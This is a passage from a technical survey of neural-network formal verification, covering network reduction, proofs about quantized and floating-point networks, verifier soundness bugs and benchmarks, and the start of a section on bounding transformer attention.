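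Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, bound the differences over the whole input set. They compute an interval for each neuron that contains its values on every allowed input. They can then replace neurons with a constant if their intervals all lie close to the same number. To keep the result sound, they multiply each removed neuron's interval by the neuron's outgoing weights and add the result to the next layer's biases, which become intervals too. This resembles freezing, but it keeps both ends of the interval, so it works whatever the neuron's direction.

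The method works for any activation function that acts on each neuron separately. It suits sigmoid neurons, many of which output values close to 0 or 1, and convolutional networks, where neighbouring pixels often have similar values. However, a new input set usually needs a new reduced network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) builds on this construction to produce proofs as well as answers, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses merged networks to find provable explanations of a network's decisions.

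### Why pruning and distillation give no guarantee

Developers often shrink networks for reasons unrelated to verification, either by pruning weights or neurons that contribute little or by distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. These methods can preserve accuracy on test data, but they do not ensure that the small network covers everything the original can do.

Suppose we prune b from the running example because it has the smaller outgoing weight. The pruned network computes 2a, which is at most 8, so it satisfies the specification that the output is at most 9, although the original network violates it. To make the pruning sound, we have to include a bound on b's contribution, which is the same as freezing b. Since b is at most 3, y is at most 2a + 3, and hence at most 11.

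Such a bound is harder to obtain for distillation because the small network's neurons need not correspond to the large network's. The verifier would have to bound the difference between the two networks' outputs over the whole input set. This requires analysing both networks together, which is a larger problem than analysing the large network alone, the task distillation was meant to avoid.

No error bound is needed if the smaller network replaces the original in use, because the proof then applies to the network that runs. Ashok and colleagues suggest this for their merged networks. Merging removed 61.7% of the neurons from an MNIST network with six layers of 1,000 neurons each, and test accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points. DeepPoly timed out after an hour on the original but finished in under 21 minutes on the merged network.

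### Architectures and sizes

That MNIST network, with 6,000 hidden neurons, is by far the largest in these experiments, but Ashok and colleagues verified only its merged version. The networks for which refinement gave a definite answer about the original had at most 600 hidden neurons, and nearly all were fully connected ReLU networks.

Liu and colleagues expect their method to work for other activation functions that never decrease, such as sigmoid and tanh, but they tested only ReLU. A convolutional network can be rewritten as a fully connected one, but recurrent networks remain an open problem for this approach. The directional method doesn't directly apply to attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information from different tokens. Attention multiplies activations by one another, so raising one activation can raise or lower the output depending on the values of the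 others.

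## What a proof about a quantized network says about the original

Merging shrinks a network by removing neurons, while quantization keeps every neuron but stores the network's numbers with less precision. Developers quantize networks to save memory and energy, so the network that runs on a phone or in a car is often a quantized version of the one they trained. A proof about either version does not automatically hold for the other.

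### Scaling, rounding and clamping

A quantized network stores its weights and activations as integers with a small number of bits. In the simplest scheme, we convert a number by multiplying it by 2^F, where F is the number of binary digits to keep after the point, and rounding the result to the nearest integer. If that integer is outside the range that the bits can represent, we clamp it to the nearest end of the range. To convert the integer back, we divide it by 2^F.

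For example, signed four-bit integers range from −8 to 7. With F = 2, they represent the multiples of 0.25 from −2 to 1.75:

- 1.2 becomes 4.8, which rounds to 5 and represents 1.25
- −0.2 becomes −0.8, which rounds to −1 and represents −0.25
- 2.3 becomes 9.2, which rounds to 9, is too large, and clamps to 7, representing 1.75

Rounding changes a number by at most half a step, which is 0.125 here, but clamping can change it by any amount. The quantized network also rounds and clamps the activations of each hidden layer, so every layer adds new errors to those it receives.

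A quantized network is not an over-approximation of the original, because it computes just one output for each input, and this usually differs from the original's output. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give the example

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂),

with the specification that the output is at least 2.7 on the input (0.749, 0.498). In real arithmetic the output is 2.745, which meets the threshold. With six binary digits after the point, and any further digits cut off, the inputs become 0.734375 and 0.484375. The output is then about 2.69, which violates the specification. If the specification were that the output is at most 2.7, the quantized network would satisfy it and the original would not, so proofs can fail to transfer in both directions.

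The result also depends on the rounding rule. Rounding to the nearest step instead of cutting off digits turns the inputs into 0.75 and 0.5. The output is then 2.75, which meets the original threshold.

### More bits do not always help

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) shows that a specification can hold at a low precision and fail at a higher one. Part of the paper's example network computes 1.5 × (1 − x/2) in three steps and cuts off extra digits after each multiplication. The results for x = 1.5 are as follows.

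| Binary digits after the point | x/2 | 1 − x/2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Real arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The specification that the result is at least 0.3 holds with one digit, fails with two and holds with three. With one digit, the first step makes x/2 too small, so subtracting it makes the result too large. With two digits, only the last step loses precision, and it makes the result too small.

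Giacobbe and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons, including inputs, and quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits. They checked whether changing each pixel by one or two grey levels could cause an error, and obtained exact answers at every precision for 244 images.

| Bits | Robust only before quantization | Robust only after quantization | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
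| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% |

Most of the failures at 6 bits are probably ordinary misclassifications, since the 6-bit network misclassified 26.6% of the unaltered images. At both 9 and 10 bits, only one image was robust for the original network but not the quantized one, and only one was the reverse. A proof about the original would therefore still have been wrong about the quantized network for one image. Some images were robust at 7 bits but not at 9 or 10.

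Test accuracy may not reveal such differences. In another experiment, Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores out of 100. They calculated that the predicted scores of two students identical except for gender could differ by at most 15 points at 10 bits and 22 at 6 bits. The average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points at every precision.

### When a proof transfers

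A proof about the quantized network transfers to the original if the largest difference between their outputs is known and small enough. If no output differs by more than e on any allowed input, a lead of at least m for the correct output in the quantized network means a lead of at least m − 2e in the original. This is because the correct output can be up to e lower in the original and another output up to e higher.

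If m = 0.3 and e = 0.1, the original network keeps a margin of at least 0.1, so the robustness proof also holds for it. If e = 0.2, the guaranteed margin is −0.1, which is too low to establish robustness. Outputs of 1.0 and 0.7 could become 0.8 and 0.9, which would change the answer. The original network may still be robust, because its outputs may differ by less than 0.2 or in directions that don't reduce the margin.

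The condition is the same in both directions, so we can verify whichever network is easier. But the bound e has to hold for the whole input set, not just for test inputs. A proof about the quantized network also covers only the inputs that its integers can represent, not the inputs in between that the original accepts. This doesn't matter for photographs with 256 possible values per pixel if the quantized network reads those values directly, but it can for continuous sensor readings.

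Subtracting 2e can be too cautious, because rounding often moves two outputs in the same direction. A verifier can instead bound the change in the margin directly.

### How QEBVerif bounds the error

Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, compute such error bounds for ReLU networks with quantized weights and activations. Their example network has two hidden neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−0.7x₁ + 0.8x₂)
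- y = 0.3h₁ + 0.7h₂

The inputs are stored as integers, from 6 to 12 for the first and from 3 to 9 for the second. The original network divides them by 15, so x₁ is in [0.4, 0.8] and x₂ is in [0.2, 0.6]. The quantized network divides them by 16, and its weights and hidden activations are rounded to multiples of 0.25.

The obvious way to bound the difference between the two networks' outputs is to bound each output separately and subtract. DeepPoly bounds the original output within [0.108, 0.327], and interval analysis bounds the quantized output within [0.0625, 0.4375], so the outputs could differ by up to 0.33. This bound is loose because it compares the two networks' outputs on different inputs.

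QEBVerif instead tracks the difference between matching neurons through the layers. If w and x are the original weight and activation, and w̃ and x̃ the quantized ones, then

w̃x̃ − wx = w̃(x̃ − x) + (w̃ − w)x.

The first term is the previous layer's error multiplied by the new weight, and the second is the error from rounding the weight. QEBVerif adds these up over all incoming connections, then adds the error in the bias and up to half a step for rounding the result. For h₁, this puts the difference before the ReLU between −0.194 and 0.133, and rounding the result accounts for 0.125 on each side.

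The ReLU and the clamp need a case analysis. If both versions of a neuron are certainly positive and below the upper limit, the difference between them stays the same, and if both are certainly negative, it becomes 0. At the output, the difference lies in [−0.245, 0.118], so the error bound e is 0.245. Checking all 49 possible inputs shows that the largest error is 0.152.

A second version of the analysis uses linear bounds like DeepPoly's instead of intervals. If neither version proves the required limit on the error, QEBVerif describes both networks exactly as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then either finds an input whose error exceeds the limit or proves that none exists, so the method is complete.

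Zhang and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu networks and on MNIST networks with up to four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. For a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, they posed 150 problems at each precision, pairing each of 30 images with five error limits. The linear bounds alone proved 35 of these at 4 bits, 102 at 6 bits and 128 at 8 bits. Bounding the two networks separately proved at most two at any precision. On the largest network, the linear bounds proved only 27 of 150 at 8 bits.

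The full method was tested on an ACAS Xu network and the four smaller MNIST networks, with an hour allowed per problem. Linear bounds alone settled 60.19% of the problems, and adding the integer program raised this to 85.67%. Giving the solver the bounds on the hidden neurons' differences as extra constraints raised it to 88.59%.

These figures do not measure how often a robustness proof would transfer, because Zhang and colleagues bound only the error in the predicted class's output. The transfer condition also needs bounds for the other classes, which the same method could compute. On the network with two layers of 512 neurons, the average error interval at 8 bits was 2.39 wide. If another class's error lies in the same interval, the verified network needs a margin of more than 2.39 for its proof to transfer.

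### Verifying the quantized network directly

If only the quantized version will run, verifying that version is enough, and no error bound is needed. One approach is to translate the network into a formula over bit-vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits, and use a solver to search for an input that violates the specification. The formula reproduces each multiplication, sum, rounding step and clamp exactly, so the result applies to the integer calculation the device performs.

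The solver's speed depends greatly on how the formula is written. Unlike floating-point addition, integer addition gives the same result in any order if no number overflows. This let Giacobbe and colleagues replace each long running sum with a balanced tree that adds numbers in pairs. For their 6-bit MNIST network, the change cut the median time per image from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. The 10-bit network still took almost 9 hours.

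Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, first run interval analysis on the quantized network. If the intervals show that a neuron never reaches one of its limits, the formula given to the exact solver can omit that case. The intervals also show how many bits each intermediate sum needs. On a 6-bit MNIST network with 52,650 parameters, the median time for the problems each method solved fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. The complete method solved 318 problems, but only 107 without interval analysis. Much of the gain therefore came from a coarse abstraction, even though the exact solver produced the final answer.

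Integer programming is another exact approach. It represents rounding with a whole-number variable that must lie within 0.5 of the unrounded value. A clamp needs extra variables that are 0 or 1 and select which case applies. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach for networks quantized with the PyTorch software library. PyTorch's scheme allows any positive scale, not just powers of two, and adds an offset before rounding.

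Their tool, EQV, also searches for counterexamples and uses bound propagation. To propagate bounds through rounding, it widens them by half a step on each side, and it rewrites each clamp as two ReLUs so that existing relaxations apply. On an MNIST network with two layers of 512 neurons, with pixel changes of up to 4 grey levels and a five-minute limit, integer programming alone ran out of time on 97 of 100 images, and adding bound propagation reduced that to 16.

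With 30 minutes per image, EQV proved that network robust on 88% of images and left 11% undecided. When the allowed change doubled to 8 grey levels, it proved robustness on only 16% and left 82% undecided. Huang and colleagues also found that the original networks were more robust to small changes, but the quantized ones were more robust to larger changes.

In a binarized network, weights and activations can only be −1 or 1, so a verifier can translate the network into a logical formula with true-or-false variables. Take a neuron that outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is positive and −1 otherwise. It outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the statements "x₁ is 1", "x₂ is 1" and "x₃ is −1" are true. A SAT solver, which looks for values that make a formula true, can then check the whole network. Still, Huang and colleagues cite evidence that binarized networks have been even harder to verify at scale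 than real-valued ones, which is consistent with the competition results on the traffic-sign networks.

### Why fewer bits can make verification harder

Henzinger and colleagues proved that deciding whether a quantized network can violate a specification is PSPACE-hard, while the same problem for real-valued ReLU networks is only NP-complete. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

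The proof encodes statements such as "for every a there is a b such that …", where each variable is true or false. If "for every" applies to k variables, they have 2^k combinations of values, so a rule for choosing b needs a table with 2^k entries. A single neuron with 2^k bits can hold this table. The output condition checks all the entries at once with bitwise logical operations.

The theorem relies on two assumptions. First, the specification can apply logical operations to whole bit-vectors, which is more than robustness requires. Second, the number of bits per neuron is written in binary, so a neuron with 2^k bits adds only about k digits to the problem's description. With 8-bit neurons, a counterexample is short and we can check it quickly by running the network, so deciding whether one exists remains in NP. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to verify the quantized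 networks that people use.

The activation function's shape is a more practical reason for the difficulty. Linear programming can handle each of a ReLU's two straight pieces as one case. But rounding turns the sloping piece into a staircase with up to 2^k steps for k bits, and treating each step as a separate case takes far too long. Using fewer bits reduces the number of steps but makes each one taller, so a linear relaxation needs a wider band around the staircase.

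Zhang and colleagues' results on one ACAS Xu network show the effect of this band. For the smallest input regions, QEBVerif's linear bounds proved all 25 error limits at 10 bits but none at 4 bits. At least 15 of the limits do hold at 4 bits, because bounding the two networks separately proved that many, but the others may be false. Bit-vector solvers instead tend to do better at low precision, because fewer bits give them a smaller formula.

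### Error bounds for quantized transformers

Most studies of quantized language models measure the error instead of bounding it. For example, *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) reports that storing weights in 4 bits changed a model's final internal state by an average of about 24.5% of its length across three datasets. Other inputs could produce a larger error, so this figure cannot serve as the bound e.

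*When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) derives formulas that bound the worst-case error in the output of attention and of whole transformer layers. The user supplies limits on the sizes of the vectors involved and on their quantization errors.

Other work bounds the error while the model runs. A transformer stores a key and a value for each earlier token. Attention scores every key against the current token's query, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and uses these weights to average the values. Quantizing the stored keys can shift the weights, and quantizing the stored values changes the numbers being averaged.

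*Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (Calver, 2026) bounds both effects for LLaMA 3.1-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. This seems to be the largest model with published bounds of this kind, though work on the subject is recent. The system stores keys in 8 bits and values in 4, and keeps the 16-bit originals in slower memory. At each step, it computes how far the output of each attention head (one of the parallel attention calculations in a layer) could be from the result with the originals. If a check fails, the system can repeat the calculation with the originals.

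A sound bound may still be too loose to be useful. In *WitCert*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that Calver's bound permits no compression at any practical limit on the shift in attention weights. They compared against their own version of Calver's system because no public code was available. Their alternative, tested on Qwen2.5-7B, stores a summary of the actual rounding error for each key. It gives informative bounds for 8-bit storage, but for 1 or 2 bits the bounds exceed the largest possible shift.

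Such a bound is also easy to get wrong. Wei and colleagues describe a plausible formula that passed 32,256 of their own checks but is unsound. Suppose two tokens each have a weight of ½, and each score may be wrong by up to 0.1. If one score is 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, a weight of about 0.050 moves from one token to the other, but the formula gives a limit of 0.0064. The corrected formula gives a limit of 0.111. The unsound formula doesn't allow for two errors with the same maximum size having opposite signs. The checks missed this because they compared averages over many queries, and a bound can hold on average while failing for individual queries.

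Neither system bounds the error in the model's final output, so neither provides the e that the transfer condition needs. Calver explicitly limits the guarantee to one attention head at one step. Combining such bounds across a whole model could give a very loose result, because a worst-case bound must allow for errors from different layers adding up. Wei and colleagues found that heavily compressed models keep working partly because these errors cancel.

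## Proofs over real numbers and networks that run in floating point

Even an unquantized network rounds its numbers when it runs. Most networks compute in floating point, which stores each value using a fixed number of significant binary digits (24 in single precision, 53 in double) and a power of two. Nearly every operation rounds its result to a value the format can store, so a proof about the real-valued network may not hold for the program that runs.

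### The order of addition

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. Just above 2^53, double precision can store only even numbers, so it must round 2^53 + 1. If the computer rounds down, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, because the first addition returns 2^53. Adding the same terms in the order 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1, the exact answer.

A neuron in a large network may add up thousands of products, and parallel hardware splits this sum among many threads. The program may combine their partial sums in whatever order the threads finish, so two runs on the same input can give different results. The order also depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. The network's file doesn't specify the order either. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks,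 leaves out many implementation details.

### When bounds cover the program's output

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact real arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network could produce, given the number format, rounding rule, hardware, software and possible orders of operations.

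Careful implementations of interval arithmetic round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the interval contains the exact real-number result. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval also contains the program's floating-point output if the verifier uses the same precision as the program and adds the terms in the same order. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so if both terms of an addition lie in their intervals, the rounded sum lies in the resulting interval.

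This guarantee fails if the program adds the numbers in a different order from the verifier. If the verifier computes (1 + 1) + 2^53, every step is exact, so both bounds equal 2^53 + 2. A program that rounds down and computes (2^53 + 1) + 1 gets 2^53, which is outside the bounds. Zonotopes and linear bounds have the same problem because their implementations also evaluate each sum in one particular order.

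A verifier could get a valid lower bound by adding the terms in the order that gives the smallest result, but this order is hard to find. Starting with the largest term does not always work. If the computer rounds to the nearest double-precision number, adding 1.25 to 2^53 three times gives 2^53 + 6, because each addition rounds the 1.25 up to 2. Adding the three small terms together first gives only 2^53 + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the best order is NP-hard in general.

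To test existing tools, they built MNIST classifiers that work normally in some environments and misclassify almost every image in others. For one of them, processing ten images at a time instead of one on a graphics processor raised accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%. They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images:

- All ten configurations missed misbehaviour that appears only at a different precision from the verifier's own.
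- All ten detected the problem in the easiest of three networks that are sensitive to the order of addition.
- On the second of these networks, MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and all three configurations of β-CROWN missed it. DeepPoly, DeepZ and the two tools that refine their bounds, RefinePoly and RefineZono, detected it.
- All ten missed it in the hardest network.

The verifiers missed a possible behaviour of the hardest network, though that network worked normally in all eight environments tested. The successes on the second network may be luck, since these methods have no theoretical guarantee.

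Two earlier studies had already exploited rounding errors. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presented pairs of similar images for which MIPVerify, a complete verifier, wrongly ruled out a change of class. The first image was so close to the limit of robustness that rounding errors in PyTorch could determine the class of the second. Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to such errors because they certify inputs up to that limit.

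In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed a network that causes rounding errors in the optimisation solver that some complete verifiers use, so those verifiers fail to detect the network's bad behaviour. When Szász and colleagues repeated the attack, it still worked on MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, but not on β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly or DeepZ.

### Making proofs cover rounding

One remedy is to fix the order of operations. A developer can choose deterministic kernels, low-level routines that always add in the same order, and the verifier can copy that order along with the precision and rounding rule. But the proof then covers only that setup, so a new library version or a different batch size can invalidate it. Fixing the order can also slow the network down.

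A stricter approach is to write the network as a C program and verify the program itself. Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that a benchmark for this approach includes networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and that verifiers solve few of its problems.

In fixed-point arithmetic, the order of additions doesn't change the result unless there is overflow, and Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks as a way to avoid floating point. However, these networks round more coarsely and are harder to verify exactly, as described in the previous section.

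A verifier can also bound the rounding error for every order at once. Let u be the largest relative error from rounding one result, which is 2^−53 in double precision with rounding to nearest. Unless a number overflows, the computed sum of n products differs from the exact sum by at most

((1 + u)^n − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values),

plus a tiny term for numbers very close to zero. For the terms 2^53, 1 and −2^53, this gives a limit of about 6, while the actual error is at most 1.

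Murray carries this bound through the layers of a network and adds the result to a fast robustness check. The original check uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly the correct class's lead can change as the input changes. If the lead at x is more than Lε, no change of length up to ε can alter the answer in real arithmetic. Murray's check requires

lead at x > Lε + E₁ + E₂,

where E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the lead at x, and E₂ bounds it for all the allowed inputs. E₁ is needed because the program's lead at x may be larger than the exact lead. Murray also proved the method's soundness in the proof assistant Rocq, but for only one order of addition.

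However, the check certifies fewer inputs. The table shows the share of test inputs certified in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and used the measurements to tighten the error bounds.

| Test set | Ignoring rounding | With error margin | With margin and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
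| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because rounding error grows with the size of the numbers in the input, and CIFAR-10 inputs are large compared with the changes allowed. The network's size is not the cause, since a network with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points on handwritten characters.

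Adding an error margin once at the output can preserve many more certifications than widening the bounds at every operation. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, takes the second approach. In single precision, it kept only 7.3% of its correctly classified and certified CIFAR-10 images, even though Murray undercounted GPUPoly's rounding errors. Murray's method, which adds the margin once, kept 76.6%. In double precision, neither method lost any.

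Murray's method certifies nothing in half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits. For a sum of 3,072 products, the number needed for a CIFAR-10 image, the limit on rounding error is about 3.5 times the sum of the products' absolute values. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, and Murray expects that modelling this would make useful certificates possible.

For ordinary networks, ignoring rounding may do little harm in practice. Murray searched for errors in a formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic but assumes the network does too. On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for input changes of about two millionths or less, and none for test images at the standard radii. The search could have missed some, but most certified images had more than enough slack.

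This protection disappears if an adversary chooses the weights. Murray altered the MNIST network to amplify its rounding errors, which lowered its accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. At the standard radius, at least 24 of the altered network's 9,549 certificates were false. On an altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 were false. The check with error margins rejected all of these false certificates, but it certified nothing on the altered networks.

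### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier's own calculations also round, and according to Murray, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou don't account for this. Programming mistakes can cause false proofs too. At VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. Not all of these were false proofs; for example, a late bug made Agate output invalid counterexamples.

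The competition can also miss false proofs, because it usually detects one only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, reports a proof when the outputs it has sampled and optimised look safe, a method its developer acknowledges is unsound. The organisers nevertheless credited it with 204 proofs and recorded only two incorrect results.

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke the limits very slightly, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers computed the output with a fixed version of the reference software. If this output counted as a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool received its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. The reference software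 also uses floating point, so cases very close to the limit still depend on how it rounds.

A more direct test gives verifiers false specifications whose counterexamples are hard to find. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks on other inputs nearby. They kept 206 counterexamples, spread over 26 networks, that strong attacks could not find. They also included specifications without a planted counterexample, so developers could not assume every specification was false.

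Three of the four verifiers tested reported false proofs. The 2023 version of Marabou reported them for 19 of the 20 hidden counterexamples in vision transformers and for all ten in one network with tanh neurons. The cause is unknown, though Marabou's developers suspect its interaction with an outside solver. The same version had reported proofs for every specification in a vision-transformer benchmark at VNN-COMP 2023, and the organisers later found those proofs to be unsound.

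α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its average. Both relied on a library that assumed neighbouring windows never overlap or leave gaps, and it silently gave wrong bounds when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. None of the verifiers reported a false proof on the fully connected networks or on the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling.

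In the version of this benchmark used at VNN-COMP 2025, every specification has a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues regard any reported proof as a likely bug. This makes errors easy to recognise, but developers also know the right answers in advance.

### Proof certificates

Users don't have to trust a verifier if it provides evidence that a simpler program can check. A counterexample is such evidence, because anyone can run the network on it. For a proof, the verifier can record the cases it considered and how to combine each case's inequalities into a contradiction.

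For the absolute-value network with x in [−1, 1], a proof that y is at most 1.5 can split on the sign of x. If x ≥ 0, then y = x and x ≤ 1, while a violation would need y > 1.5. Together these give 1.5 < 1, which is false, so this case contains no violation. The case x ≤ 0 works the same way. The checker confirms the arithmetic using exact fractions and checks that the cases cover the whole input set. Neither check depends on how the verifier found the cases.

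The certificate can become very large because it needs an entry for every final case, and some proofs split the problem into more than a billion cases. The certificate also proves a statement about the real-valued network, so it still needs an error margin to cover floating-point execution. Zhou and colleagues note that the certificates Isac and colleagues introduced in 2022 work with only one verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates for all proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

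### Machine-checked and machine-written operations

*ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduced the language used by ProveSound, the tool from the first section that checks abstract operations. An operation takes tens of lines in this language, compared with thousands in existing libraries. The original checking procedure covered only networks up to a fixed size, and Singh and colleagues extended it to any number of layers. If an operation is unsound, ProveSound can return a counterexample. A compiler can turn the checked operations into a working program, but users then have to trust the compiler.

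With an automatic checker, even an unreliable author can write the operations. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses a language model to propose several versions of an operation and a second model to repair errors in the code. ProveSound then tests each valid version. If all are unsound, the system scores how far each is from being sound and gives the best one back to the first model with its score and a counterexample. This repeats until a version passes or the system reaches its attempt limit.

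Gu and colleagues illustrate this with HardSigmoid, a function that is 0 up to x = −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 3, and stays at 1. They found no DeepPoly operation for it in the literature that was sound on every input range. Reusing the upper bound for ReLU, a straight line between the ends of the graph, would be a natural mistake. If x ranges over [−1, 5], this line has the value 7/9 at x = 3, where HardSigmoid is 1, so the checker would reject it. The constant 1 would be a sound upper bound, but often a loose one.

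The language model's mistakes can therefore waste time or give loose bounds, but a correct checker will still reject any unsound operation. Gu and colleagues report that the accepted operations are as precise as hand-written ones for common functions, and that the system found precise operations for functions that had none.

Murray also used AI to develop the Rocq proofs about rounding. Rocq checked the proof steps, and Murray checked that the definitions, assumptions and main theorems had their intended meaning. The certifier used in the experiments is a separate program, with about 2,000 lines of Python for the floating-point extension. Murray audited this code and tested parts of it against a verified certifier, but there is no formal proof that it implements the theory correctly.

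## Abstracting attention in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, need their own abstractions because attention multiplies activations together, and the relaxations for ReLU don't cover such products.

### What a transformer computes

A transformer replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Each layer then updates these lists, first with attention and then with a small feedforward network that processes each token separately.

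An attention head computes a query q, a key k and a value v from each token. To update token i, it gives every token j the score

sⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of the query and key lists. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1,

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)),

and the head averages the values with these weights, giving a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ. Transformers also use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean from a token's numbers, divides them by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.

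### Why attention is harder than a ReLU layer

Attention multiplies uncertain quantities twice, first queries by keys and then attention weights by values. If x and y both range over [−1, 1], the graph of xy is a saddle that curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another, so no single plane stays close to it everywhere.

Softmax adds another difficulty because each weight depends on every score. For two tokens whose scores each range over [−1, 1], each weight ranges over [0.119, 0.881]. Interval bounds allow both weights to be 0.881 at once, which gives a total of 1.76, although the true total is always 1. If both tokens have a value of 10, the head always outputs 10, but interval analysis gives [2.4, 17.6].

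Layer normalization causes a similar loss. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) gives an example based on the language model GPT-2 small, which represents each token by 768 numbers. Suppose these numbers are all equal and we add a vector of length at most ρ to them. The largest possible variance is then ρ²/768. A verifier that bounds each number's squared deviation from the mean separately must allow almost ρ² for each, so its bound on the variance is 767 times too large.

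### Keeping the total at 1

Early methods split softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and products, and relaxed each separately. This loses much of the connection between the attention weights. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) keeps their sum at exactly 1 by finding the true worst case over all scores within their intervals.

Suppose the two tokens in the example have the values 10 and 12. The output is a weighted average, and raising a token's score pulls the average towards that token's value. The output is therefore largest when the second score is 1 and the first is −1, which gives 11.76. Interval bounds on the weights give an upper bound of 19.4. With n tokens, the verifier needs to check only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ ways to put every score at one end of its interval. This is because, if we sort the tokens by value, we can always reach the maximum by setting the scores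 above some point in the list to their upper bounds and the rest to their lower bounds.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested this on small attention models that classify images cut into patches. For models that tell handwritten zeros from ones using 16 patches, it proved that pixel changes of up to 0.03 could not change the classification for 77.8% of correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. With all ten digits, it proved this for only 1.2%, compared with 0.1% for CROWN.

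They also proved that, when the values are fixed, no sound method that uses only the score intervals can give a tighter bound. A tighter bound requires knowing how the scores vary together or how they vary with the values. For example, let one token have score t and value 1 − t, with t in [−0.5, 0.5], and let the other token's score and value both be 0. Combining the highest score with the highest value gives an upper bound of 0.93. But the value is highest when the score is lowest, so the true maximum is 0.57.

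### Bounding the products

Shi and colleagues published the first robustness verifier for transformers in 2020. It bounds each product xy above and below by a plane, so that linear bound propagation can continue through attention. For x and y in [−1, 1], its upper bound is

xy ≤ x − y + 1.

This holds because (x + 1)(1 − y) is never negative. The method could handle changes to at most two words. In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues adapted zonotopes to transformers, and their method could handle changes to every word in longer sentences. It was also faster, but its bounds were no tighter.

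Exact verification is possible for some small transformers. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) replaced softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise linear alternative, and used mixed-integer programming to find the largest input change a model could withstand. On a lane-departure warning task, the transformers were not always more robust than ordinary feedforward networks.

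More recent work returns to the planes. By symmetry, xy ≤ y − x + 1 is also a valid upper bound. Each plane reaches 3 at one corner of the square, but their average is the constant 1, which is the true maximum of xy. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two planes by writing their minimum with a ReLU:

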